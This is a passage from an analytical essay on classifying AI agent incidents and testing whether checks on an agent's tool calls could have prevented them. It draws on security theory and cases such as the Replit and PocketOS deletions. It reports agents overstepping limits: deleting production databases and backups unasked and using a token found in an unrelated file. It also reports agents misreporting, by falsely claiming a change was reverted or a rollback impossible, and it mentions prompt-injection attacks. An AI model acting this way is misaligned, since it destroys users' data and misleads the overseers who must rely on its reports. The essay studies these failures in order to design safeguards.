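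ASI10, Rogue Agents, concerns the agent's own conduct. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe it as misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and they give the "Replit meltdown" as the example. TechRepublic goes further and defines rogue agents as ones that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. The public record of the Replit case doesn't establish malice, since a model that misjudged its surroundings could have done the same. An action check might stop a rogue agent's command even if nobody knows the agent's motive.

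### Faulty parts and chains of causes

Software engineers sort failures by the part that needs repair. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 bug reports and code changes from 40 projects that build agent software in the programming language Python. They drew a sample of 385 in proportion to the types of project, read each one and grouped similar faults until they had 34 types in four dimensions:

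- reasoning and control, such as a wrong model setting or an agent that fails to stop (86 faults)
- context and memory, such as a misread file (67)
- tools and outside services, such as a badly formed request (62)
- infrastructure and reliability, such as incompatible software versions (155)

These published counts add up to 370, slightly short of the sample. The most common root causes were data in a form the receiving program did not expect (28.0%) and changes in other software the project relied on (21.9%). The team also surveyed 145 practitioners, who rated the fault types 3.97 out of 5 on average for relevance to their work.

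Most of these faults need an ordinary bug fix. When an installation fails or a program crashes on a filename, there is no harmful call for an action check to block. But some faults could lead to a harmful action later. In 47 cases the software handled errors badly, for example by suppressing them, which can leave an agent with wrong information about its environment. If the agent then deletes something it shouldn't, an incident catalogue might list the failure as "wrong target" without mentioning the bug.

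Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, try to keep the whole chain of causes in view. They adapted methods from aviation and other fields in which investigators trace an accident from an organisation's practices to an individual's error. Their framework has three kinds of cause:

- System factors are choices in the agent's development, including its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the software around the model.
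- Contextual factors concern the particular task, the tools the agent could use and the information it had. A tool with more access than the task needs belongs here.
- Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. The researchers use the term for analysis and do not assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

They illustrate cognitive errors with an agent that adds a payment service to a website. It might overlook existing code, misunderstand that subscriptions require recurring charges, choose a less secure card form, or leave out error handling.

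Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as their worked example. The system factor was that the software around Copilot filtered out neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The contextual factor was a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request, or may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They say that investigators would need activity logs, the model's reasoning and documentation of Copilot's defences to determine more.

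An investigator can use this framework to find several remedies for one incident, which is not possible with a single root cause. But the framework is much harder to apply to hundreds of public reports, because the companies hold most of the evidence. Even a complete analysis would explain the failure but might not show that a given check would have stopped it. The investigator would still have to compare the call with the check's rules.

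### Failures as users report them

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covers 547 operational safety failures from ordinary work with coding agents. Three language models went through the GitHub issues of 13 AI coding tools and models and picked out 789 that seemed to concern safety. Human reviewers then checked each one. The researchers also screened 68,816 academic papers, kept 185, and used both collections to build a taxonomy of 33 risk types in seven dimensions.

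The most common risks were violated constraints, destructive operations, bypassed authorization and deception. More than 65% of the incidents arose while the agent was fixing a bug or setting up software. The researchers rated the severity of 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical. These are complaints that users chose to file, so a typical failure may be less severe.

An issue in this study can have several labels, and one example shows why. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live web service without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. It also added a software component that did not work in that environment, which crashed the service. A rule protecting existing files could have stopped the first change, and an output check comparing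 the agent's claim with the files could have exposed the false report. The incompatible component needed a test before release. Labelling the whole issue a "constraint violation" would hide the need for the output check and the test.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues classify what went wrong between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. They developed their categories from a random subset of 200 of their 695 incidents, revising them over more than sixteen rounds, and then coded the full set. Two coders working independently on 139 incidents reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 for the categories. The result is 12 failure modes in three stages:

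- During interaction: boundary violation (261 incidents), unclear provenance of information (224), unclear agent role (88), insufficient control (81) and limited visibility (38).
- When something is wrong: an undetected failure (152), no timely intervention (60), a failed intervention or handoff (42) and no effective repair (42).
- Over time: drift in the agent's behaviour (56), unhealthy dependency on the agent (54) and delegated authority that extends too far (44).

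An incident can have more than one mode, so the counts add up to 1,142. The researchers also record how independently the agent was working, and all 12 modes occur at both low and high autonomy.

These categories are useful for designing what users can see, stop and undo. They are a less reliable guide to which failures action checks can catch. For example, the mode "no timely intervention" includes an incident at the software company PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. But the agent was using an access token issued for managing domain names, which also allowed it to delete production data. A token limited to domain names would have blocked the deletion, however fast the agent acted.

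The categories can also hide the fact that a check existed and failed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues classify an outage at Amazon's cloud service under overextended authority. They say Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve production changes. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls rather than the AI tool. On either account, the system did not apply the two-person rule to that operation.

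### One deletion under several schemes

These schemes differ widely on how to classify the Replit deletion. Sotiropoulos and colleagues treat it as a case of rogue agents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues treat it as insufficient control and emphasise that the agent ignored a constraint its user had set in advance. Al Hasan and Biswas cite it as a sign that agents struggle to follow instructions and reason about their operating context. Wang and colleagues use a code freeze as their example of instruction disregard, which would fit Replit, but when they recreated the incident they tested the shared database as its cause. An investigator using the framework of Ezell and colleagues could list the lack of a way to enforce a freeze, the access to live data and the agent's misjudgement as successive causes.

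These descriptions are compatible because each concerns a different aspect of the same event, but they suggest different remedies. "Rogue agent" suggests better training, "insufficient control" suggests better ways for users to constrain the agent, and the shared database suggests separate environments. None of them includes the exact call a check would have received or the facts it would have had about the database.

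Those details can change whether a given check would stop the failure. In the version that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the agent is asked to repair a search function during a freeze. The project's test suite recreates a table in the database that the live site also uses, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair erases the production records. The command is `make test`, which developers run routinely. A rule that holds commands containing an explicit table deletion would not stop it, but a credential that could not write to production data would prevent the damage. If the original agent typed the deletion command itself, the rule could have worked too, although all the labels above would be the same in both versions.

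Incidents with the same root cause can also differ in whether a check on actions can catch them. If an agent obeys a malicious email and sends a confidential file to an outside address, a check on outgoing email could hold that call. In four of the injection attacks that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, however, the agent put an image into its reply, and the product sent data to the attacker when it displayed the image. The root cause is "untrusted instruction" in both cases, but in those four attacks a check that covers only tool calls would have had nothing to refuse when the data left.

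## The test for whether a check on actions can catch a failure

A failure's harm and root cause do not settle whether an action check could have stopped it. That depends on the call the agent made, on what a check would have known at that moment, and on the rule the check would have applied. Six questions cover these points:

1. Did the harm pass through an action the check can see?
2. Could the check run before the effect?
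3. Was the fact that made the action wrong available then?
4. Could someone have written the rule before the incident?
5. Would the rule let ordinary work through?
6. Does the rule constrain the effect, or only one form of the action?

The questions draw on computer security research going back to the 1970s and on the difficulties that come up when people sort real failures, but none of the sources contains this list. Questions 1 to 3 are about the incident and may be answerable from the public record. Questions 4 to 6 are about a rule, so someone must propose one before they can be answered. For example, the claim that "guardrails" would have prevented a deletion is too vague to test, but the claim that a read-only credential would have prevented it can be tested.

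### Reaching the action before its effect

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks a list of permitted uses whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" in the cells. An action check applies the same idea to an agent's tool calls.

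Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. One Honeywell computer of the time failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even when it was doing work for a user. The operating system itself could not qualify as the monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

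Agent software can fail in similar ways. An agent that can edit its own permissions file can tamper with the check. A check on the shell tool is not always invoked if the agent can change the same file through another tool. A classifier trained on examples is too complex to test completely, so the evidence that it works can only be statistical.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls the requirement to check every access "complete mediation". It also advises being suspicious of any design that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed. A user who clicks "always allow" while an agent works on a test copy creates this problem if the agent later connects to the live system.

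These requirements explain why the first question refers to an action "the check can see". The answer is no if the harm came from a message to the user or from a step the agent left out. It is also no if the agent used a tool that the check doesn't cover, although a different check might have covered it. Fatmi describes one way to close such gaps, in which the check issues a signed token for each call it permits and the tool rejects any call without a matching token. In his own tests, none of 10,000 calls sent directly to a tool got through. But he had built the test tools to require the token, so the result doesn't apply to a tool that runs whatever it receives.

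The second question is whether the check happens in time to stop the action, which rules out checks that only log a call after it has run. A check that runs before the tool call is rarely too slow. Fatmi measured a median decision time of about 2 milliseconds on an ordinary developer's computer, and 95% of decisions took less than 10 milliseconds. Human approval takes much longer, but the action waits for it.

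### What a monitor can enforce

A check may be in the right place at the right time and still be unable to enforce a given rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out where this limit lies. He considered monitors that observe the steps of a running program and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has the history of the current run. It has no information about what the program will do later, or about what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derived three conditions that any rule must meet if a monitor like this is to enforce it:

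- The rule judges each run by itself, because the monitor observes only one run.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can mend it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation stand in the hope of a repair.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor would never reach the point of rejecting it.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a *safety property*. The term is older than the current debate about AI safety and has a narrower meaning. Let S be the set of runs that the rule allows, σ any run, and σ[..i] its first i steps. The rule is a safety property if, for every σ:

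σ ∉ S ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ S for every continuation τ

Every run that the rule forbids has a finite beginning that already breaks the rule, whatever happens afterward. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes the "bad thing" in such a rule as finitely observable and irremediable.

Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce all of them, because it also has to be able to stop whatever would break the rule. His example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, because a violation shows up after a finite time and nothing can undo it, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

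### Three rules for an agent

**No deletion in production without approval.** A run breaks this rule when the agent deletes production data without approval. The run up to that point is enough to show the violation, and a later approval can't undo it. The rule is therefore a safety property, and a check needs very little memory to enforce it. The check forbids deletion until an approval arrives, permits one deletion, and then forbids deletion again. Basin et al. (2012) also count access rules that depend on a run's history among those a monitor can enforce.

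The proof assumes that the check recognises deletions, production systems and genuine approvals. Recognising them is much of the practical difficulty, and the theorem doesn't show how to do it.

The rule that an agent must eventually tell the user the truth is a *liveness property*, meaning that it requires something good to happen at some point. No finite part of a run can prove that the agent broke this rule, so it is not a safety property. If an agent deletes a database and says nothing about it for an hour, or for any finite time, it could still report the deletion in its next message.

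Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. A monitor can forbid a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop actingAltogether. An action check could likewise refuse all further changes until the agent has reported the last one. This rule is a safety property, and it puts some pressure on the agent to report. But an agent can also comply by stopping work, which leaves the user uninformed.

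A ban on false statements, by contrast, is a safety property, because an agent violates it visibly and permanently the moment it sends a false sentence. Enforcing it requires an output check, since the sentence isn't in a tool call. The theorem therefore doesn't explain every failure that action checks miss, because some failures break enforceable rules outside what those checks examine.

**Secret data does not influence what outsiders see.** Suppose an agent reads a confidential list of planned redundancies and then writes "The office closes at four on Friday" in a public calendar. If it would have written the same thing if the list had been empty, it has leaked nothing. If it writes "four" only when the list contains names, an outsider who knows the pattern can learn that redundancies are coming. The agent's calls in this run are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires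 knowing what the agent would have done with a different list.

Clarkson and Schneider show with a small example that a monitor that judges single runs cannot always tell a program that leaks a secret from one that doesn't. One program may print 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Another program always prints the secret bit, and so leaks it. But every run of the leaking program is also a possible run of the harmless one, so a monitor that accepts all runs of the harmless program must also accept all runs of the leaking one. Clarkson and Schneider call rules about whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) likewise treats information flow as impossible to judge from individual runs.

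Some secrecy rules become ordinary safety properties if two copies of a program run side by side and a monitor compares them. This would be awkward with an AI agent. Running it twice takes more compute, and the two copies must not both act on the real world. A language model also often gives different answers to the same input, so a difference between the runs might not come from the secret.

### Data-flow tracking as a stricter rule

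Software that protects secrets usually enforces a simpler rule that is strict enough to rule out the leak. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The check only needs to record whether the program has read a file. The rule is a safety property, and if the check detects every way of reading files and sending messages, the program can't send the contents of files in messages.

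Data-flow tracking refines this approach by following labels. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early version in a system called ADEPT, which gave each file the highest classification of any data that went into it. An action check for agents can similarly mark a document as confidential when the agent reads it, then block the agent from sending anything derived from it to an outside address.

A rule against sending after reading causes false alarms. If an agent reads a confidential salary table and then orders lunch by email, the rule would block the order even though it leaks nothing. Labels help when software can tell which data went into which output. This is hard with a language model, because everything in its input can affect everything it writes. A tracker that can't see inside the model has to treat all later text as possibly confidential, at least until the agent starts afresh without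 the document. Designers can loosen the rule by letting the agent send certain fixed messages or by asking a person to release a text, but they need a separate argument that each exception won't leak the secret.

A leak may be addressable even though no check can enforce the secrecy rule exactly. Whoever sorts the failures has to name the stricter rule that a check would enforce instead and count the work that rule would block.

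### Monitors that hold back actions or read programs

Schneider's monitors can only stop a program or let it continue. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), object that real monitors often do more. They analyse a monitor that can suppress an action or insert one of its own. It can make an action appear to the program to have gone through while holding it back, then release it later if the whole sequence turns out to be acceptable. Databases work similarly when they group changes into a transaction and make them permanent only at the end.

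Such a monitor can enforce rules called infinite renewal properties. An endless run satisfies one of these rules exactly when it keeps reaching points where everything so far is acceptable. These rules include all safety properties and some that are not safety properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually carry out an audit. The monitor enforces this rule by holding back every action until the audit happens, so if the audit never happens, no action takes effect.

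This allows a better version of the rule about telling the user the truth. An agent could make its changes on a staging copy, and the check could release them only after the agent has sent the user a report that matches the log of changes. If the agent never sent a report, its changes would never be released. Comparing the report with the log still requires an output check, but the two safeguards together can prevent unreported changes.

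The method works only if the effect can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't withhold an email until the reply arrives, because the reply depends on the email being sent. The same applies to a payment if the agent needs the seller's response before it can continue. The extra power also doesn't solve the secrecy problem, because these monitors still observe one run at a time.

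Other mechanisms use knowledge of the program. Schneider's definition excludes software that analyses a program before it runs or modifies it, and he left open how much power such software adds. Hamlen later showed in a dissertation that program rewriting can enforce strictly more policies than all other known approaches combined. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, corrected parts of the earlier theory and gave a more exact account of what monitors can enforce.

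These results help little with the language model itself, since nobody can predict its behaviour from its weights the way a compiler can work out what a program will do from its code. But the scripts an agent runs are ordinary programs. In the rebuilt Replit incident, a check that read the script behind `make test` might find the instruction that recreates a database table. It could then refuse the command or change the script so that the tests use a different database.

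Schneider's theorem therefore limits one design of check. A check that can delay effects or inspect scripts may still enforce a rule that is not a safety property, so anyone who calls a failure addressable should say which of these powers the check has.

### Facts available at the time

The tool call alone seldom shows that an action is wrong. A €5,000 payment to a supplier may be correct, or it may be the second payment of the same invoice. A check could find the duplicate if it kept a history of payments or had access to the accounts. But if the buyer had cancelled the order by telephone and nobody had written it down, no check could have detected the error.

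In Schneider's theory, the steps that a monitor observes can include the state of the system, so a check can look something up in the accounts, but it can't use a fact that comes to light only afterwards. People who read an incident report already know that the database was live or that the invoice was a duplicate, and can easily assume that the software had this information too. The third question therefore requires more than somebody at the company knowing the fact: it must have been stored in a definite place before the action, and the check must have had a way to read it.

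### Rules written after the fact

Anyone who knows how an incident ended can write a rule that would have prevented it, such as a ban on the exact command the agent ran. Such a ban is a safety property by Schneider's definition. But if rules like this counted, every failure that occurred through a visible call would be addressable, and the verdict would carry no information about the next incident.

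Writing a list of forbidden commands is harder than sorting old incidents, because the writer has to think of the dangerous commands in advance instead of reading them from a record. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and that to prove a system meets it, "one must demonstrate that every possible threat has been anticipated".

The opposite mistake is to accept a rule that is too general. To count, a rule has to be specific enough for software to apply, and general enough that someone could have written it without knowing about the incident. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, published in 1975, holds that every program should have only the privileges it needs for its job. It is too general to count because it doesn't specify which tables a coding agent needs to change this week. If it did count, someone could claim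 that a suitable rule existed before every agent failure.

Two kinds of evidence can support a yes. One is a document written before the incident, such as a company policy, a product manual or an industry standard, that contains the rule or something close to it. The other is success on cases that weren't used to write the rule. For example, a researcher could write rules using only the incidents before a certain date and then test them on later ones. This is stronger evidence than a reader's feeling that the rule was obvious, because most rules seem obvious after the damage is done.

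Whether a check could have caught a failure also depends on when the failure happened. A strange failure may be unforeseeable the first time, but an identical one six months later is foreseeable because the first case is public by then. A catalogue that applies the same rule to every entry, including the failure that inspired the rule, will overstate how much people could have prevented.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommend "fail-safe defaults", under which a system refuses everything that nobody has explicitly permitted. This reduces the need for foresight, because the rule's author has to list what the agent needs but doesn't have to name the dangerous commands. Mistakes also come to light sooner, because a missing permission stops work and someone complains, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden commands may go unnoticed until an agent finds it. This approach suits an agent that only answers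 questions about orders much better than it suits a general coding agent, because nobody can list in advance every command a coding agent will legitimately need.

### Letting ordinary work through

The test needs a question about whether the agent can still do ordinary work. Otherwise, every failure would count as addressable, because switching the agent off prevents them all. Ligatti and colleagues call a monitor *sound* if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and *transparent* if it does not change acceptable runs in any way that matters. A monitor that blocks everything is sound but useless. Schneider likewise notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but may block acceptable runs.

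Even a small rate of false alarms can make a rule unworkable, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 database calls in a month and one of them would be disastrous. A rule that holds the disastrous call and 2% of the others sends a person about 200 requests for approval, only one of which matters. The person may well approve that one along with the rest. For a similar reason, Saltzer and Schroeder list "psychological acceptability" among their design principles, meaning that people must be able to routinely use a protection mechanism correctly.

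Catalogues of failures can't show whether a check would interfere with ordinary work, since they contain none. That evidence has to come from logs of successful sessions or from tests in which the agent does similar tasks without the hazard. Common sense is sometimes enough when a rule is narrow. For example, a €10,000 cap on single payments will rarely block a legitimate purchase at a company whose agent buys stationery. But data is needed before anyone claims that ordinary work could continue under a rule that holds every command affecting a database.

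### Effects and forms

Schneider warns that his rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has identified every way to send a message, some of which may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent with a shell can do most things in many ways. For example, it can delete a table with a database command, run a script that deletes it, restore an old copy over the new one, or remove the database file. A rule that looks for the database command covers only the first of these methods. A credential without write permission constrains the effect, because the database rejects the change whichever method the agent uses.

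Fatmi's software rewrites each call in a standard form, which solves only part of this problem. In his example, three requests for the same email differ in the order of their fields, a stray space and an empty extra field, and the software reduces them to one form. This prevents an agent from evading a rule by writing the same call differently. But a deletion command and a test script that deletes the same table are different actions in any standard form, even though both delete the data.

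How much this matters depends on why the agent acts. Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of protection excludes features that only prevent mistakes, and they say it would be wrong to credit a system with security because it has them. They were thinking of determined users, who look for another way in. An agent under an attacker's influence may do the same, and so may an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle to its task. But most of the incidents Wang and colleagues collected that caused harm in the wild had no attacker, and an agent that makes an ordinary mistake will often use the most common command. A rule that recognises only that command could prevent a good number of accidents, so it deserves some credit, but less than a rule that constrains the effect.

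### Four verdicts

The answers lead to one of four verdicts on each harm:

- **Addressable**: at least one stated rule gets a yes to all six questions.
- **Partly addressable**: a stated rule gets a yes to the first four questions, but it would limit the harm without preventing it, catch only some forms of the action, or block enough ordinary work that people would probably loosen it.
- **Not addressable**: the evidence is good enough to judge, and it gives a clear no to one of the first three questions, or no proposed rule could have been written beforehand and used in practice.
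- **Undetermined**: the verdict depends on a question that the public evidence doesn't answer.

A clear no to any of the first three questions means a check on actions can't catch the failure, even if other answers are missing. For example, if a customer lost money because a chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist, and the chatbot made no tool call, the check had no action to examine, whatever permissions the chatbot had.

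"Undetermined" has to be a separate verdict because published accounts often leave out which tools the agent had and how any safeguard performed. A vendor who counts unclear cases as addressable, or a critic who counts them as failures of action checks, will misstate what the checks can do.

One record may describe several harms, and each needs its own verdict. The record as a whole is addressable only if all its harms are. If only some are, it is partly addressable, and the sorter should give the verdict for each harm. "Addressable" doesn't mean that the company had such a check, that any product includes one, or that it would have worked in that incident.

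### The Replit incident

The deletion of Jason Lemkin's production database is a useful test case because two plausible rules lead to different results. One rule holds any command that explicitly deletes a table until a person approves it. The other gives the agent read-only access to production data.

| Question | Hold explicit table deletions | Read-only access to production |
|---|---|---|
| Could the check see the action? | Yes, if the agent issued the deletion command itself | Yes, every change has to reach the database |
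| Could it run before the effect? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the necessary fact available? | Yes, the command itself is enough | Yes, to Replit, which ran the database |
| Could someone have written the rule earlier? | Yes | Yes |
| Would ordinary work get through? | With interruptions, since developers delete tables routinely | Yes, but only if development has its own database |
| Does it constrain the effect? | No, a script could delete the same data | Yes |

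The answers about timing depend on Replit having supplied both the agent and the database, so its software could have refused the command before it ran. For the read-only rule, the relevant fact was that the database served a live application, which Replit knew because it had designed the service around a single database. An outside company whose check received only the text of the command might not have known this.

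Hindsight is a minor problem here, because people could have chosen these checks without foreseeing that an agent would ignore instructions in capital letters. Keeping unfinished work away from live data is a direct application of least privilege, and many software companies already enforced code freezes through their release systems.

With a single shared database, read-only access would have blocked the agent's ordinary work of building the application. Replit could have imposed read-only access during the freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, but only if users could declare a freeze through a setting that software enforces. At other times, read-only access required the separate databases that Replit introduced afterwards. The deletion is therefore addressable if the remedy includes separate databases. For someone who could only add a check to the service as it stood in July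 2025, with neither the freeze setting nor separate databases, it was partly addressable, because the available rule would have caught one form of the command but also interrupted routine work.

The false claim that a rollback was impossible fails the first question, so an action check can't address it. Whether a check could catch the creation of the 4,000 invented people is undetermined, because the public accounts don't show the calls that created them, what the agent had been asked to do at that point, or whether anything marked them as invented. A rule would need those facts to distinguish a deception from the test data that developers routinely make up. The record as a whole is partly addressable.

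### Where a check is worth its cost

A failure can pass all six questions and still not justify a check. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases how much monitoring an agent needs on the stakes of its actions, how reversible they are, and what its design enables it to do. High stakes include access to sensitive personal or financial data and the power to alter critical systems, while scheduling and summarising are low-stakes work. The report counts payments, sent messages and deleted or overwritten data as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. An agent that chooses and combines its own tools needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure.

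These grounds matter because checks cost money and attention. According to Partnership on AI, monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agent, and badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm users or miss critical failures. A rough calculation shows how stakes and reversibility affect the decision:

expected saving per action = chance of a serious error × loss × share of such errors the check stops

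Suppose that one in 100,000 commands that delete production data is a mistake costing $200,000, and that a human reviewer catches half of these mistakes. Review then saves an average of $1 per command. If the reviewer costs $60 an hour and takes 30 seconds per command, each review costs 50 cents, so it is worth doing. For edits to a document whose earlier versions are easy to restore, a mistake might cost $20. At the same error rate, review would save a hundredth of a cent per edit and still cost 50 cents. These figures are invented, but real ones can easily differ by as much, so a single approval rule for all of an agent's actions makes little sense.

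Whether an action can be undone depends on the surrounding system as well as on the type of action. Partnership on AI lists deletion as irreversible, but Lemkin recovered his data through a rollback. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups along with the database. A company that keeps backups out of the agent's reach loses less from every mistaken deletion, including those that no rule covered, and can then let the agent delete more without asking. Backups don't help when a confidential file has gone to a stranger or a recipient refuses to return a payment. A check before such actions take effect may be the only chance to prevent the loss.

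## Failures that show in the action, and what the check must know

Failures differ in how much information a check needs beyond the proposed call. That information may be in a cloud provider's records, the user's earlier messages or the logs of other agents. A check could have caught the first of the six cases below by looking up a single fact, and each later case requires more. Each verdict comes from applying the test's six questions to a stated rule.

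### PocketOS: where the target belongs

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. The company lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the events in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that some login credentials did not match.

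The agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, a string that works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses. The agent sent Railway a single web request with the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID, and Railway carried it out. This deleted the production database and also its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

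The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars that PocketOS's customers no longer had on record. He spent the day helping those customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. The OECD incident monitor's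 entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery. The remaining harm was several days of disruption and manual work.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token could do everything. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's interface made the broadest one the easiest to create. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, for example to one project or one environment. Only one type, which Railway designed for outside applications, has finer permissions. A token for changing the live service's web addresses has to work in production, so even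 one limited to production could presumably have deleted the volume there.

The following rule would have held the call:

Before an agent deletes a storage volume, the check should look up which environments use it. If production is one of them, or if the lookup fails, the check should hold the request until a person types the volume's name through a channel the agent cannot use.

The request shows that the operation is a deletion, but it identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A check would have had to look up in Railway's records whether the volume was in production. It would also have needed a way to reach a person, such as the text message or email Crane suggests. It would not have needed information about the agent's task, the agent's reasons or the token's purpose.

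The rule does not depend on hindsight either, because Railway's dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours and let customers undo it. The API did not. Any request to delete a volume has to go through Railway's systems, so a check there could have caught this deletion however the agent worded its command.

Railway was much better placed than Cursor to stop the deletion. A check inside Cursor would have seen only a shell command with a web address and an ID. Without access to Railway's records, it could have held every web request that deletes something, but it could not have picked out this one. According to the agent's later account, the written rules forbade destructive commands in git, a program that manages versions of code. A filter that enforced this wording literally would have let a web request to Railway through.

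Requiring approval would also cause problems for Railway's other customers. Abdelwahab explains that the API ran such calls immediately because automated deployment scripts rely on that, and nobody is present to type a volume's name when a script runs. So Railway instead now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours, and the customer can undo them until then. The delay requires no lookup and doesn't interrupt scripts, but a customer who wants data gone at once has to wait.

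Neither remedy covers every way to lose a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer who had wiped data with a command inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply called these "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards apply to the deletion of a volume. If an agent empties the tables but leaves the volume in place, a check on volume deletions won't stop it.

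### Lobstar Wilde: how much the agent is sending

A payment can go to the intended recipient but be the wrong amount. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000. He describes what followed in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply, 52 million tokens. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token for people who begged in replies to its posts. One man asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana network's currency) to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens, then sent him all the tokens in the wallet.

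Reported values for the transfer range from about $250,000 (ForkLog) to $441,000 (Wang and colleagues) and roughly $450,000 (Pash). Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, explains most of the gap. The tokens were worth $250,000 at the market price when the agent sent them, and over $420,000 after the price later rose. The recipient got only about $40,000 for them, because there were too few buyers for so many tokens.

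The accounts also differ on the cause. Wang and colleagues mention a token amount in the wrong unit among the ordinary hazards behind such incidents. Pash blames lost memory. The agent's earlier session had crashed over a tool name longer than 200 characters, and he had to start a new one. In the new session, the agent learned from the old transcripts to give tokens away, but not that the wallet already held 52 million of them. After its purchase, it checked the balance and mistook the total for the amount it had just bought. Pash's account is the better evidence because he had access to the wallet and the transcripts, although he is still interpreting the agent's behaviour.

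A rule that holds any transfer worth more than $1,000 would have stopped this one at every reported value, including the $40,000, so the check would not have needed to know which value was correct. The rule would have let through the agent's usual gifts and the $500 payments it made later that day to people who carried out tasks for it.

The unit of the cap matters, though. A limit in SOL would not have applied, because the agent was sending a different token. For a limit in that token, someone would have had to work out that $300 bought about 60,000 at the time, and update the figure as the price moved. A limit in dollars needs a current price, which can be unreliable for a token that few people trade. The check could avoid prices by holding any transfer of more than half the wallet's balance of a token, but it would then also hold ordinary gifts of any token that the agent buys only to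 give away.

Pash had already limited his risk, in a sense, by putting only $50,000 in the wallet. The strangers' gift then made the wallet worth several times more without any decision by him. A cap on outgoing payments would have still applied however much money came in. It could have stopped the transfer, provided that the software holding the wallet's key enforced the cap and the agent had no other way to use the key.

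### DataTalks.Club: what the command would destroy at that moment

The effect of a command can change while the agent works. Alexey Grigorev, who runs courses through the DataTalks.Club community, lost the community's course platform this way on 26 February 2026 and published a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

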